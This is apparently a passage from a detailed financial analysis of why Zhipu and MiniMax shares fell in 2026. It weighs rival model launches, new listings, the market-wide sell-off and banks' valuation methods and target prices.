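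Those buyers overlap only partly with the owners of the two Chinese shares. Zhipu did not offer its shares to US persons, so American funds probably had few to sell. Mainland investors cannot buy American shares through Stock Connect. International funds based elsewhere are the most likely to switch, since they can own both and may have wanted Chinese developers mainly because the American ones were private.

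For those funds, Anthropic may be the better value despite its size. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, or about 27 times the $65 billion ARR in Rhodium Group's comparison. Although Zhipu trades at only 15 times ARR, Anthropic keeps far more of each dollar of revenue after direct costs. Its shareholders therefore paid about $41 for each dollar of annual gross profit, compared with $58 at Zhipu and $50 at MiniMax at October prices. These figures are rough, and the real gap is probably wider because Anthropic's revenue was still growing after Rhodium's estimate.

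Anthropic's listing came too late to take money directly from the two shares before 22 October, though some funds may have sold early to prepare for it. Trading since then doesn't clearly show competition for money. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). MiniMax and Zhipu were rising sharply at the same time, which should not happen if investors were moving a fixed amount of money between the three. A general improvement in mood about AI shares explains the rises better, but a few days of trading are weak evidence.

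### Did the listing news move the shares?

Investors knew early on that rivals were coming. The 凤凰网 report on StepFun in June mentioned that Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong. Two weeks later, investors still pushed Zhipu's shares to a record high of HK$2,980.

Moonshot's plans to list became much firmer in the autumn. Around the time of its reported filing, in the first days of September, Zhipu's shares fell about 24% but MiniMax's fell only 8%. If investors were selling both to buy Moonshot, the two should have fallen by similar amounts, so Zhipu probably had other problems as well.

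October fits the listing explanation better. On 8 October, two days after Bloomberg's report on Moonshot, Zhipu fell 7.6% and MiniMax 13.7%, but the Hang Seng Tech Index also fell 2.9% that day. From the close on 7 October to 22 October, each share lost about a third of its price, cutting their combined market value by roughly $18 billion. Even if Moonshot's listing had caused all of that fall, which is very unlikely, it would account for only about 12% of the $150 billion.

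### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July, and Zhipu's shares fell about 40% over the next two trading days. This is the clearest case of a rival's product lowering either company's share price.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open-weight model released before it. Moonshot said it performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, and one independent ranking, by Arena.AI, put it first in the world. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese developer to need another six months to get that close.

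Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for the American model Fable 5, but that was still about 17 times the $0.87 DeepSeek was charging for V4 Pro at the time. Even so, demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within 48 hours.

Zhipu was especially exposed because its shares had risen in June on the strength of having the best model that developers everywhere could use, and a month later Moonshot had a better one. MiniMax, which investors had not valued for having the best model, fell slightly more than half as much as Zhipu on 17 July.

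K3 doesn't explain all of this fall. A sell-off in chip shares was already under way, and on the same day the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and the technology investor SoftBank 9%, as Gordon reported. On Sunday 19 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that Moonshot had told investors it could list in as little as six months, at a valuation above $30 billion. Zhipu fell about another 17% on Monday, which could reflect K3, the planned listing or both.

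Part of the fall after K3 was also temporary. By mid-August, just before the next sharp fall, Zhipu had recovered from about HK$920 to about HK$1,200, still below its price of roughly HK$1,540 before K3. MiniMax had reached about HK$334, some 30% above its price before K3. The prospect that mainland investors could be allowed to buy MiniMax from 6 August may have helped.

### Why a better model and a new listing are different problems

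A better model from Moonshot can take customers from Zhipu, which lowers the revenue investors expect Zhipu to earn, even if Moonshot never lists. DeepSeek, for example, was unlisted when its V4.1 Flash launch sent MiniMax and Zhipu shares down by about a tenth in September.

A new listing gives investors somewhere else to put their money, which lowers the price they will pay for MiniMax and Zhipu shares even if the two companies' expected revenue stays the same. This could happen even if the newcomer's models were mediocre. StepFun sells little that competes directly with Zhipu's coding models, but a fund that wants shares in a Chinese model developer could still buy StepFun's instead.

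Postponing Moonshot's listing might help the shares recover, because funds would have less reason to make room for it, but Zhipu's customers could still move to Kimi. Zhipu might win customers back by releasing a better model than Moonshot's, though investors would still have a third share to choose from.

IT-Times reported that both shares dropped sharply again on 26 October, after Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's listing timetable had been public for almost three weeks by then, so the new model is a more likely cause than the listing. The $150 billion does not include this drop, which came after 22 October.

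Once Moonshot lists, its competition for investors' money will be harder to separate from its competition for customers, because the money it raises would pay for computing. 晚点LatePost reported that after K3 came out, Moonshot had so little spare capacity that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. With another $5 billion, it could serve many more subscribers, including some who now pay Zhipu.

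## How much of the fall came from the market as a whole?

The wider market probably accounts for between 15% and 30% of the $150 billion fall. Chinese technology shares fell heavily in the autumn, but MiniMax and Zhipu had already lost most of their value by mid-July. The Hang Seng Tech Index was about 5% higher on 21 July than just before Zhipu's June high. The market explains more of the later losses. On 22 October, when MiniMax closed below its offer price, both shares fell only slightly more than the index.

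### A bear market on the mainland

Bloomberg estimated that mainland Chinese shares lost $2.4 trillion of market value between a high in May and late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China's Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). That figure does not include MiniMax and Zhipu, which trade in Hong Kong, so their $150 billion loss is additional.

The CSI 300 index, which covers 300 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, reached its highest close on 22 June, the day Zhipu's shares hit their record. It fell from 5,059.66 points to 4,036.30 by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China's CSI 300 Enters Bear Market After 20.2% Drop From June Peak* (2026). A bear market usually means a fall of at least 20% from a high. The index rose 1.7% the next day, which left it about 19% below its June high.

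Technology shares fell much further. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in less than four months. These figures come from *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times. Even after the fall, the STAR 50 traded at about 100 times its companies' past earnings, down from nearly 250, while the Nasdaq 100 in the US traded at about 30 times.

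Goldman Sachs calculated that AI companies made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares on the mainland and in Hong Kong, and 57% of trading. A fall in AI shares therefore lowers the whole market, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the market from the effect of AI shares.

Until late October the fall was mainly Chinese. The Nasdaq had led US shares to a record early that month and was still only 6% below its high. In November AI shares fell around the world. EQS Newswire's press release *Behind the USD6 Trillion Global AI Rout* (2026) put the loss at $6 trillion, which is best read as a rough estimate. The $150 billion does not include the November losses.

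### What worried investors

Reuters found no obvious trigger for the Chinese sell-off. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the US or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Bloomberg also cited doubts that heavy spending on AI infrastructure would earn enough profit, weak demand in China and the lack of a broad government spending package. Retail sales in September were only 1.1% higher than a year earlier.

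Conditions outside China did not help share prices. In late October, Brent crude oil cost more than $111 a barrel and ten-year US government bonds yielded nearly 5%, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.

The US banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July and was moving to ban Chinese optical parts from data centres. Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu makes robots or optical parts, so these restrictions probably affected their shares mostly through investor sentiment.

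High interest rates matter more for companies whose profits are years away. If investors want a return of 4% a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today. If they want 5%, it is worth $61, or 9% less. For a profit due next year, the same change in rates lowers its value today by only 1%. MiniMax and Zhipu don't expect to make a profit for the foreseeable future, so higher rates should hurt them more than most companies. But an extra percentage point or so of interest cannot explain an 85% fall in a share price.

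Losses on the mainland can also spread to Hong Kong through investors who own shares in both places. By mid-morning on 22 October, mainland investors had sold HK$2 billion more in Hong Kong shares than they had bought, according to a headline that appeared alongside *港股跳水，恒生科技指数跌超4%，网易跌超6%* (卢, 2026).

### How to subtract the market

The simplest method is to subtract the index's percentage change from the share's. On 22 October, Zhipu fell 7.1% and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 5.0%, so by this measure about two percentage points of the fall came from Zhipu's own problems.

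This assumes that Zhipu normally moves by the same percentage as the index, which is unlikely. When investors become less willing to take risks, they tend to sell the riskiest shares first, and a young company with large losses is riskier than Tencent. A share's usual response to the market is called its beta, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the index falls 1%. If Zhipu's beta were 2, it would have been expected to fall about 10% on 22 October, when the index fell 5.0%, so it held up better than expected.

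A reliable beta for either company is hard to calculate. On 18 June, Zhipu rose 26% while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.4%, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指跌1.59%、科指跌1.39%* (2026). With less than a year of trading data, a few days like that can hide the market's effect. A volatile share also doesn't always have a high beta, because much of its volatility can come from the company's own news.

The table below uses a beta of 2 for both companies, which probably overstates the market's contribution to the fall. The adjusted columns show each share's move minus twice the index's move.

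| Date (2026) | Hang Seng Tech | Zhipu | MiniMax | Zhipu, adjusted | MiniMax, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | +1.7% | ≈−8% | −15.7% | −11 | −19 |
| 5 June | −1.8% | ≈−9% | ≈−16% | −6 | −13 |
| 8 June | −2.7% | +1.3% | −8.4% | +7 | −3 |
| 9 June | +0.3% | ≈−13% | ≈−8% | −14 | −9 |
| 17 July | ≈−4% (midday) | −28% | −16% | −20 | −8 |
| 28 August | −0.3% | ≈−6% | ≈−4% | −5 | −3 |
| 10 September | ≈−2% (during the day) | −10.3% | −9.0% | −6 | −5 |
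| 8 October | −2.9% | −7.6% | −13.7% | −2 | −8 |
| 15 October | −2.7% | ≈−10% | ≈−12% | −5 | −7 |
| 22 October | −5.0% | −7.1% | −6.5% | +3 | +4 |

### From company problems to a general sell-off

The falls in early June look specific to the two companies. The index rose on 1 June, when MiniMax launched M3 with its new billing rules, according to a headline carried with 黄 (2026), *“大模型双雄”下挫，MINIMAX-W跌超16%，智谱跌超9%*. 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌0.37% 智谱跌逾13%* reported that the index also rose slightly on 9 June, when Zhipu fell more than 13%.

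From 29 May to 12 June, the index fell by roughly 7% to 10%, judging by the daily figures, while Zhipu fell 45% and MiniMax 53%. Even if both shares had a beta of 2, meaning they tend to move twice as much as the index, the market would explain less than half of either fall.

On 9 July, around the time the lock-ups expired, MiniMax fell 18% while Zhipu rose 11%. A general move in technology shares cannot explain both.

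The market fell after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the index was down more than 4% by midday on 17 July. A beta of 2 would explain about half of MiniMax's loss that day and less than a third of Zhipu's. Zhipu fell sharply again the following Monday. On 10 September, when DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, the same adjustment leaves more than half of each share's fall unexplained.

October looks different, because the index fell nearly 10% from 7 to 22 October while each of the two shares lost about a third of its price. If the shares had a beta of 2, the market's fall would explain more than half of theirs. On 8 October the index closed at its lowest level in two years (金融界, *港股收评：恒指跌1.43%、科指跌2.89%创两年新低*, 2026), and it fell further in the next two weeks.

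The fall on 22 October was very broad. Alibaba lost 6.1%, the battery maker CATL more than 7% and the games company NetEase 6.5%, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒生科技指数跌5%* (2026). MiniMax also lost 6.5%. Earlier losses had brought its shares close to their offer price of HK$165, and the market-wide fall took them below it, which made headlines.

### AI shares or new listings?

MiniMax and Zhipu might also have fallen because investors were selling shares in newly listed companies in general. On 15 October, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren, two AI chip designers that had also recently listed in Hong Kong, fell more than 13% and 11% respectively. Those falls were about as large as MiniMax's and Zhipu's, although neither company sells tokens.

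But older companies linked to AI fell heavily too. Yangtze Optical Fibre and Cable, which has traded in Hong Kong for more than a decade, lost over 13% that day. Transsion, a phone maker that had only just listed, lost about 5%, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指跌1.03%、科指跌2.72%* (2026). A link to AI seems to have mattered more that day than a recent listing, though one phone maker is weak evidence.

A recent listing may still make share price moves larger in both directions. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and a long-listed company, lost nearly 4% on 15 October, about a third of Biren's loss. Iluvatar CoreX rose more than 21% on 18 June, the day Zhipu rose 26%, although the index fell. Small floats could explain the larger moves, as they do for MiniMax and Zhipu.

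Ten days earlier, Iluvatar CoreX had risen more than 12% while MiniMax fell 8% (黄, 2026, *恒生科技指数下跌2.71%，芯片股大面积下挫，MiniMax跌超8%*). So in June investors were still treating new AI shares very differently from one another, but by October they were selling most of them together.

Falls on the mainland were similar in size to those of MiniMax and Zhipu after mid-July:

| Company | Business | Fall by late October |
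|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Robots | About half since its listing in August |
| MetaX and Moore Threads | AI chips; both listed in 2025 | About half since July |
| Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink | Optical parts | About 60% from highs in June and July |
| Zhipu | AI models | 58% from 17 July |
| MiniMax | AI models | 26% from 17 July |

The figures for the mainland companies are from Reuters. MetaX and Moore Threads had risen 700% and 400% on their first day of trading, so model developers were not the only new AI companies whose shares reached prices that didn't last. Manycore also lost more than half its value in October, when its lock-ups ended.

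MiniMax and Zhipu stand out for how much they had lost before the general decline. From 22 June to 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 54% and MiniMax's 65%, while the Hang Seng Tech Index rose.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Most of the days in the table were chosen because one of the two shares fell sharply. On days chosen that way, the index's movement will nearly always leave a large fall unexplained, so they can't show how the shares behave in an ordinary week. A proper estimate would use every trading day, though there would be fewer than 200 of them by October.

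Some of the same news also moves the index. Kimi K3 worried investors in chipmakers and internet companies as well as in Zhipu, so it may have caused part of the index's fall on 17 July. Subtracting the index's fall from Zhipu's would then understate K3's effect. Several kinds of news can also come out at the same time, as they did for MiniMax on 8 June.

Both companies joined the index on 8 June, so their own falls pull it down, but only slightly. At their starting weights of 0.53% and 0.36%, they accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the index's fall on 17 July.

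### From percentages to dollars

The index fell about 18% between 18 June, the last close before Zhipu's record, and 22 October. Applying that percentage to the two companies' highest closing values gives a loss of about $33 billion. This overstates the market's effect, because nearly all of the index's fall came after mid-July, when the two companies were already worth much less and the same percentage fall would remove less money.

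A better method applies the index's fall to the companies' value just before it. On 17 July, the two companies were worth HK$591 billion together. The index fell 21% from 21 July, when it stood at about 4,815 points, to 22 October. 21% of HK$591 billion is about US$16 billion.

MiniMax's shares had also been falling since March. By 21 July, the index was about 12% below its level at the start of the year. If all of that decline came after MiniMax's high, a fall of the same percentage would have cut the company's market value by about $6 billion.

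Together, these come to $22 billion, or about 15% of the loss. A beta of 2 doubles that to $44 billion, or about 30%. The lower estimate fits MiniMax better, because a beta of 2 implies that its shares would have fallen 42% between mid-July and 22 October, but they fell 26%.

However, joining Stock Connect on 6 August helped MiniMax's shares during that period. They rose as much as 22.8% that day, Caixin reported, while the index was down about 2%. From its mid-August price of HK$334, MiniMax fell by more than half, about twice as much as the index. For a share this volatile, moving the starting date by a month can change the estimated beta from about 1 to 2.

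## How do analysts value the companies, and where do they disagree?

Most of the banks that set target prices for Zhipu and MiniMax between July and November thought the shares were worth at least two and a half times their price on 22 October. But several had cut the multiples they apply to revenue while raising their revenue forecasts. The banks disagree mainly about how much of each dollar of sales the companies will eventually keep as profit.

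### From a revenue forecast to a target price

Analysts usually value a profitable company by its profits, but for Zhipu and MiniMax they have to start from revenue. They forecast revenue or ARR for a future year, multiply it by a ratio based on similar companies, and discount the result to today's value because investors have to wait for it. They then divide by the number of shares to get a target price, usually for twelve months ahead.

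The brokerage Huatai Securities cut the multiple it applies to Zhipu's 2029 sales from 27 to 20, 熵野 reported in September. That change alone lowers the value by 26%. For example, suppose an analyst expects a developer to have $5 billion of revenue in 2029. At 20 times revenue, the company would be worth $100 billion that year, and an investor who wants to earn 15% a year could pay about $66 billion for it three years earlier. At 27 times revenue, the investor could pay $89 billion.

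Zhipu's valuation multiple depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. In June, the brokerage Guolian Minsheng calculated that Zhipu's closing price on 17 June was 220 times its forecast for 2026 revenue, 85 times 2027 revenue and 31 times 2028 revenue, according to gmt8press' *Guolian Securities* (2026).

Analysts also have a lot of freedom in choosing the multiple. In January, CITIC Securities used 30 times 2026 sales and valued Zhipu at HK$53.9 billion, close to its value at listing (Zhitongcaijing's *CITIC Securities*). In February, GF Securities used 70 times 2026 sales, partly by comparison with MiniMax and the AI company SenseTime (广发证券's *智谱（02513.HK）*, 2026). Such comparisons are somewhat circular, because Zhipu looks cheaper when investors bid up MiniMax's shares.

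Revenue forecasts can affect price targets even more. In June, the investment bank CICC set a target of HK$1,250 for Zhipu, valuing it at 67 times forecast 2027 sales (中金在线, *中金：维持智谱(02513)“跑赢行业”评级 上调目标价至1250港元*, 2026). Five weeks later, Haitong International used a multiple of only 30 but set a higher target of HK$2,300 (中金在线, *海通国际：一举升智谱(02513)目标价至2,300港元 不担忧零和竞争*, 2026). The targets imply that CICC forecast 2027 revenue of about RMB7 billion and Haitong about RMB31 billion.

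### Jefferies raises its forecasts and cuts its target

On 6 September, the investment bank Jefferies raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by 37–119% and said it expected smaller losses. But it cut its target price from HK$1,299.80 to HK$1,183.79 and kept its rating at Hold.

Jefferies values each part of Zhipu separately and adds up the values. It valued the API business at 50 times expected ARR at the end of 2026, but has cut that multiple to 30. The cut was meant to bring Zhipu's valuation closer to those of foreign AI companies, according to 信報財經新聞's *大行報告丨傑富瑞削智譜目標價 可持續性存疑* (2026).

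With the multiple cut by 40%, from 50 times ARR to 30, an API business needs 67% more ARR to keep the same valuation. A business that was worth $50 billion with $1 billion of ARR now needs $1.67 billion of ARR to be worth as much.

Jefferies seems to have raised its ARR forecast by a little less than that. Zhipu was then aiming for ARR of $2.4 billion. At 30 times ARR, that would make the API business worth $72 billion, roughly the value of the whole company at the new target price. If the API business makes up nearly all of the valuation, the 9% cut in the target price implies that the forecast rose by about 52%.

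Jefferies used the lower multiple mostly because it was unsure how long the growth would last. Two new models and the return of the Coding Plan had raised Zhipu's August sales, and management had described ARR as growing in pulses as computing capacity arrived. When computing is short, training the next model also takes priority over serving customers. Jefferies also worried about Zhipu's dependence on a few large customers (李, in *智谱六连跌失守1000大关，发生了什么？*).

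### Rising forecasts and falling multiples

Other banks made similar changes. 熵野 reported that JPMorgan cut its long-term multiple for both companies from 30 to 20 after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. At the lower multiple, each company would need 50% more revenue to be worth the same. A month earlier, JPMorgan had raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16%, according to Chang and Feng in the South China Morning Post.

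In September, CICC raised its forecast of Zhipu's 2027 revenue by 27%, to RMB15.1 billion, but left its price target at HK$1,572 (中金在线's *中金：维持智谱(02513)跑赢行业评级 1572港元目标价* (2026)). At that price, Zhipu would be worth a little over 40 times its forecast 2027 sales, compared with 67 times in June.

Several banks raised their sales forecasts while the shares fell, but put a lower value on each dollar of expected sales. In the spring, by contrast, Zhipu's share price rose much faster than its sales forecasts.

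CMB International, the investment bank of China Merchants Bank, is an exception. In September, it raised its target for Zhipu to HK$1,985 because it now expected revenue to grow by 275% a year from 2025 to 2028, up from 199% (中金在线's *招银国际：上调智谱(02513)目标价至1985港元 维持“买入”评级* (2026)). Over three years, the higher growth rate doubles expected 2028 revenue from about RMB19 billion to RMB38 billion.

The brokerage CLSA became more positive about Zhipu as its share price fell. It began covering the company in June with a Hold rating because the shares traded at 57 times forecast 2027 sales (中金在线's *里昂：首予智谱(02513)“持有”评级 目标价1,500港元* (2026)). By 19 August it rated the shares Outperform and thought investors had overreacted to slower ARR growth at Anthropic (中金在线's *里昂：维持智谱(02513)“跑赢大市”评级 目标价2061港元* (2026)).

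Citi cut its target price for MiniMax to HK$533 on 6 July, citing the cool reception of the M3 model and doubts about whether users would stay, 刘 reported. In late August, Citi raised the target to HK$576 and said it expected MiniMax to reach its goal of $1 billion in ARR by the end of the year (中金在线's *大行评级丨花旗：上调MiniMax目标价至576港元，年底ARR目标料可达成* (2026)). CMB International set a target of HK$580 the next day, after MiniMax's half-year revenue beat market forecasts by 17% (中金在线's *大行评级丨招银国际：上调MiniMax目标价至580港元，商业化势头强劲* (2026)).

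Morgan Stanley reaffirmed its price target of HK$900 for MiniMax on 21 October, according to DoNews' *摩根士丹利维持MiniMax“增持”评级，目标价900港元* (2026), an automatically generated news item. MiniMax's shares fell below their offer price the next day. Morgan Stanley had expected a stronger model, M3 Pro, by the end of October, but in late November MiniMax was still preparing to release it.

The table compares targets with the closing prices on 22 October, HK$460.80 for Zhipu and HK$160.70 for MiniMax.

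| Company | Bank | Date (2026) | Target | Multiple of the 22 October price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Haitong International | 21 July | HK$2,300 | 5.0 |
| Zhipu | CLSA | 19 August | HK$2,061 | 4.5 |
| Zhipu | CICC | 1 September | HK$1,572 | 3.4 |
| Zhipu | CMB International | 3 September | HK$1,985 | 4.3 |
| Zhipu | Jefferies | 6 September | HK$1,183.79 | 2.6 |
| Zhipu | Goldman Sachs | 5 October | HK$1,560 | 3.4 |
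| MiniMax | Citi | 27 August | HK$576 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax | CMB International | 28 August | HK$580 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax | Morgan Stanley | 21 October | HK$900 | 5.6 |
| MiniMax | Goldman Sachs | 25 November | HK$760 | 4.7 |

Most of these targets run until the summer or autumn of 2027, so it is too early to call them wrong. Many of the Zhipu targets also date from before its September losses. But such large gaps suggest the targets were a poor guide to what investors would pay in the following weeks.

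Some of the banks had business reasons to be optimistic. CICC sponsored both January listings, which involved preparing the companies for the exchange and vouching for their documents, and UBS was joint sponsor for MiniMax. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley issued call warrants on both shares. These ties are a reason for a little caution, but they don't explain the pattern of ratings and targets well. CICC's target for Zhipu is among the lower ones in the table, and JPMorgan downgraded MiniMax in June.

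### Goldman's three values for Zhipu

Goldman Sachs values Zhipu with a discounted cash flow model. It forecasts the cash the business will produce each year and discounts each amount to its present value. The analyst has to state how profitable the company will eventually be, an assumption that is only implicit in a valuation based on a multiple of one year's sales.

Goldman started covering Zhipu on 10 July with a target of HK$1,880 and rated it Neutral because it thought the price was about right, according to 中财网's *智谱港股一度大跌9.7% 高盛称其12个月估值已达合理水平* (2026). On 5 October it upgraded the shares to Buy, with a target of HK$1,560. The target had fallen by 17% since July, but the share price had fallen by about two thirds.

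| Goldman's case | Zhipu's share of Chinese model revenue in 2030 | Value of the company | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 33% | $157 billion | HK$2,500 |
| Base | 22% | $98 billion | HK$1,560 |
| Bear | 14% | $32 billion | HK$510 |

In 中金在线's *高盛：将智谱(02513)评级上调至“买入” 目标价1560港元* (2026), Zhipu's market share is about a third lower in the bear case than in the base case, but its value is two thirds lower. This is probably partly because its training costs would barely fall.

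By 22 October, Zhipu's shares were 10% below Goldman's bear-case value. Either investors expected a worse outcome than the bear case, or they were selling for reasons the model leaves out, such as the January lock-up expiry.

### The optimistic case

Demand for tokens is still at an early stage. Webull reported that Haitong cited a 2026 survey by the research firm IDC in which only 18% of Chinese companies had built AI agents into their core business. If most of the others do the same, several developers can grow quickly without taking customers from each other. Zhipu raised its prices this year and still gained customers, which suggests that a developer with a good enough model can avoid the price war.

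Zhipu can now afford to train larger models. Goldman expects a flagship four times the size of the current one by the end of 2026. To prepare for it, Zhipu used GLM-5.4 to test a new design that runs 28 of the model's 78 layers twice. This makes the model about 36% deeper without adding parameters, and in small experiments, training took only about 10% more computing (东方财富网's *港股大模型双雄集体上攻 高盛看多MINIMAX目标价760港元* (2026)).

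Goldman also expects the agreements with large cloud companies to bring in high-margin revenue. It forecasts that Zhipu's ARR will reach $3.2 billion by the end of 2026, above the company's own target, and that Zhipu will make its first profit in 2029. Comparing Zhipu with Anthropic gives investors an idea of how large such a business might become. The brokerage KGI subtitled its July report, *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026), "China's Emerging Anthropic?"

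Optimistic analysts like MiniMax mainly because it runs its models cheaply. Bank of America reported that the M2.7 model eventually earned a margin of more than 40% on serving requests, and expected margins to hold up in the long run even though M3 is larger (每日经济新闻's *高盛、美银、花旗：给予MiniMax“买入”评级* (2026)). Goldman found that some Chinese chips already give MiniMax a better return on serving requests than foreign ones. Goldman also estimated that MiniMax had about $3 billion of cash after its July fundraising, enough to develop two more generations of models.

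Goldman forecasts that MiniMax's revenue will rise from $400 million in 2026 to $1.75 billion in 2027. On 22 October, the shares traded at about four times the 2027 forecast, which would be cheap even if revenue reached only half that amount.

### The pessimistic case

Revenue can grow for years without producing much profit for shareholders, because customers can switch models within days, cheaper rivals copy each advance, and every new model needs more computing power than the last. On this view, customers get most of the benefit of better technology, while the companies sell shares to pay for developing it.

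Goldman puts the new equity Zhipu has raised since July at about $9 billion, far more than the RMB25 billion ($3.7 billion) that Huxiu's July figures imply. Even Goldman expects a loss of RMB5.1 billion in 2026 and no marked improvement until 2028, according to Now財經台's *【大行報告】高盛料研發開支拖累智譜今年蝕更多* (2026).

Jefferies considers the Chinese market too crowded and prefers Alibaba and ByteDance, which have their own computing capacity, their own data and other sources of income. 王 is more pessimistic and expects the valuation gap between Chinese and American developers to widen.

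The investment research company Morningstar makes the most direct argument against MiniMax. In *MiniMax's Aggressive Multimodal Expansion Risks Capital Strain* (2026), published on 1 December, its analyst Chelsey Tam wrote that MiniMax has no moat, meaning no lasting advantage to protect its profits from competitors. MiniMax divides scarce computing power between text, video, speech and music. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot concentrate on language and coding models and have a better reputation among developers, while Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for every kind of model with profits from their other businesses.

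Tam called MiniMax's shares overvalued even though they had fallen by about 90%. Three weeks earlier, her colleague Malik Ahmed Khan had written in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic was undervalued at its listing price range, and he kept the same estimate after its first day of trading. Morningstar evidently considers Anthropic undervalued at more than $1 trillion and MiniMax overvalued at a few billion dollars because it expects only Anthropic to keep much of the value it creates.

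### Where the two sides part

Analysts disagree most about how long a better model stays ahead. Investors paid for Zhipu's lead in June, but Kimi K3 overtook Zhipu's model within a month. 吕 noted that by August developers were releasing new models almost every week. Optimists reply that Zhipu doesn't need a permanent lead if it can afford to retake the lead regularly. The record so far supports the pessimists, although Zhipu's planned flagship model will be a fairer test of what its new computing capacity can do.

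Analysts also disagree about whether customers' token use will keep growing faster than prices fall. Goldman thought in early July that the price war was ending, which turned out to be premature when the Flash models came out in the autumn. Its forecast for MiniMax is now quite cautious. It expects revenue of $400 million in 2026, which would mean about $47 million a month in the second half, 30% less than the company's August ARR implies. Recorded revenue may just lag behind ARR, but the forecast also allows for slower sales.

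Jefferies expects the gross margin of Zhipu's API business, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to fall from 24.6% in the first half of 2026 to 20.2% in the second, because new computing clusters will take time to fill. Goldman expects margins to rise and assumes that Zhipu will have an operating margin of 26% by 2035, after research and all other running costs. Zhipu's gross margin, which doesn't include those costs, is now about 26%. Even if they shrank to a quarter of revenue, the gross margin would have to almost double, to 51%, for Zhipu to reach Goldman's figure.

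The two forecasts can both be right, since one covers six months and the other nine years. But most of Goldman's valuation depends on the later years, and the half-year accounts provide very little evidence about those.

Analysts also disagree about how much foreign revenue matters. According to 杨, investors at first preferred MiniMax because it earned more abroad. Foreign customers can generally pay more, but they can also choose American models, which have become much cheaper. Zhipu earned 70% to 80% of its revenue in China by mid-2026. Goldman sees this as a solid base for growth, while 王 sees Chinese customers as the main problem. MiniMax's margin is low despite its foreign sales.

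### Is Zhipu more expensive than Anthropic?

On 22 October, MiniMax traded at about 44 times its sales and Zhipu at about 129 times, by 王's calculation. Anthropic had not yet listed, but at the $1.5 trillion valuation some investors were discussing, it would have been worth about 76 times its sales. All three ratios use revenue for the twelve months to the end of June 2026.

王 chose that period to treat the companies equally, but it puts fast-growing ones at a disadvantage. Half of the period falls in 2025, when Zhipu's API business was still tiny. The next table uses the same market values and changes only the revenue. The 2027 forecasts are from Jefferies for Zhipu and Goldman for MiniMax.

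| Revenue used | MiniMax | Zhipu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to June 2026 | 44 | 129 | 76 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 31 | 101 | – |
| ARR in August or September | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| Forecast for 2027 | 4 | 13 | – |

MiniMax is the cheapest on every measure. Zhipu is 70% more expensive than Anthropic relative to past revenue but about 30% cheaper relative to ARR, because its ARR was roughly eight times its revenue for the twelve months to June, compared with about three times at Anthropic. At its actual value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth 89 times its past revenue and 27 times its ARR, which leaves the order unchanged.

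王 put Zhipu's market value at HK$224.7 billion, about 5% more than it would be with 466 million shares. The higher value is consistent with Goldman's larger total for Zhipu's share sales.

None of these ratios accounts for cash, and MiniMax has roughly $3 billion of it. The company was worth $7.2 billion on 22 October. Subtracting the cash and adding the $830 million it may have to repay on its convertible bonds leaves about $5 billion for the business itself, or six times ARR.

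ARR is the better basis for comparison if Zhipu can keep its recent sales. If its ARR fell by 30%, to about $1.25 billion, its valuation per dollar of ARR would match Anthropic's. The two customers that Jefferies identified supplied at least 31% of Zhipu's ARR in August, so losing both would remove nearly all of the discount.
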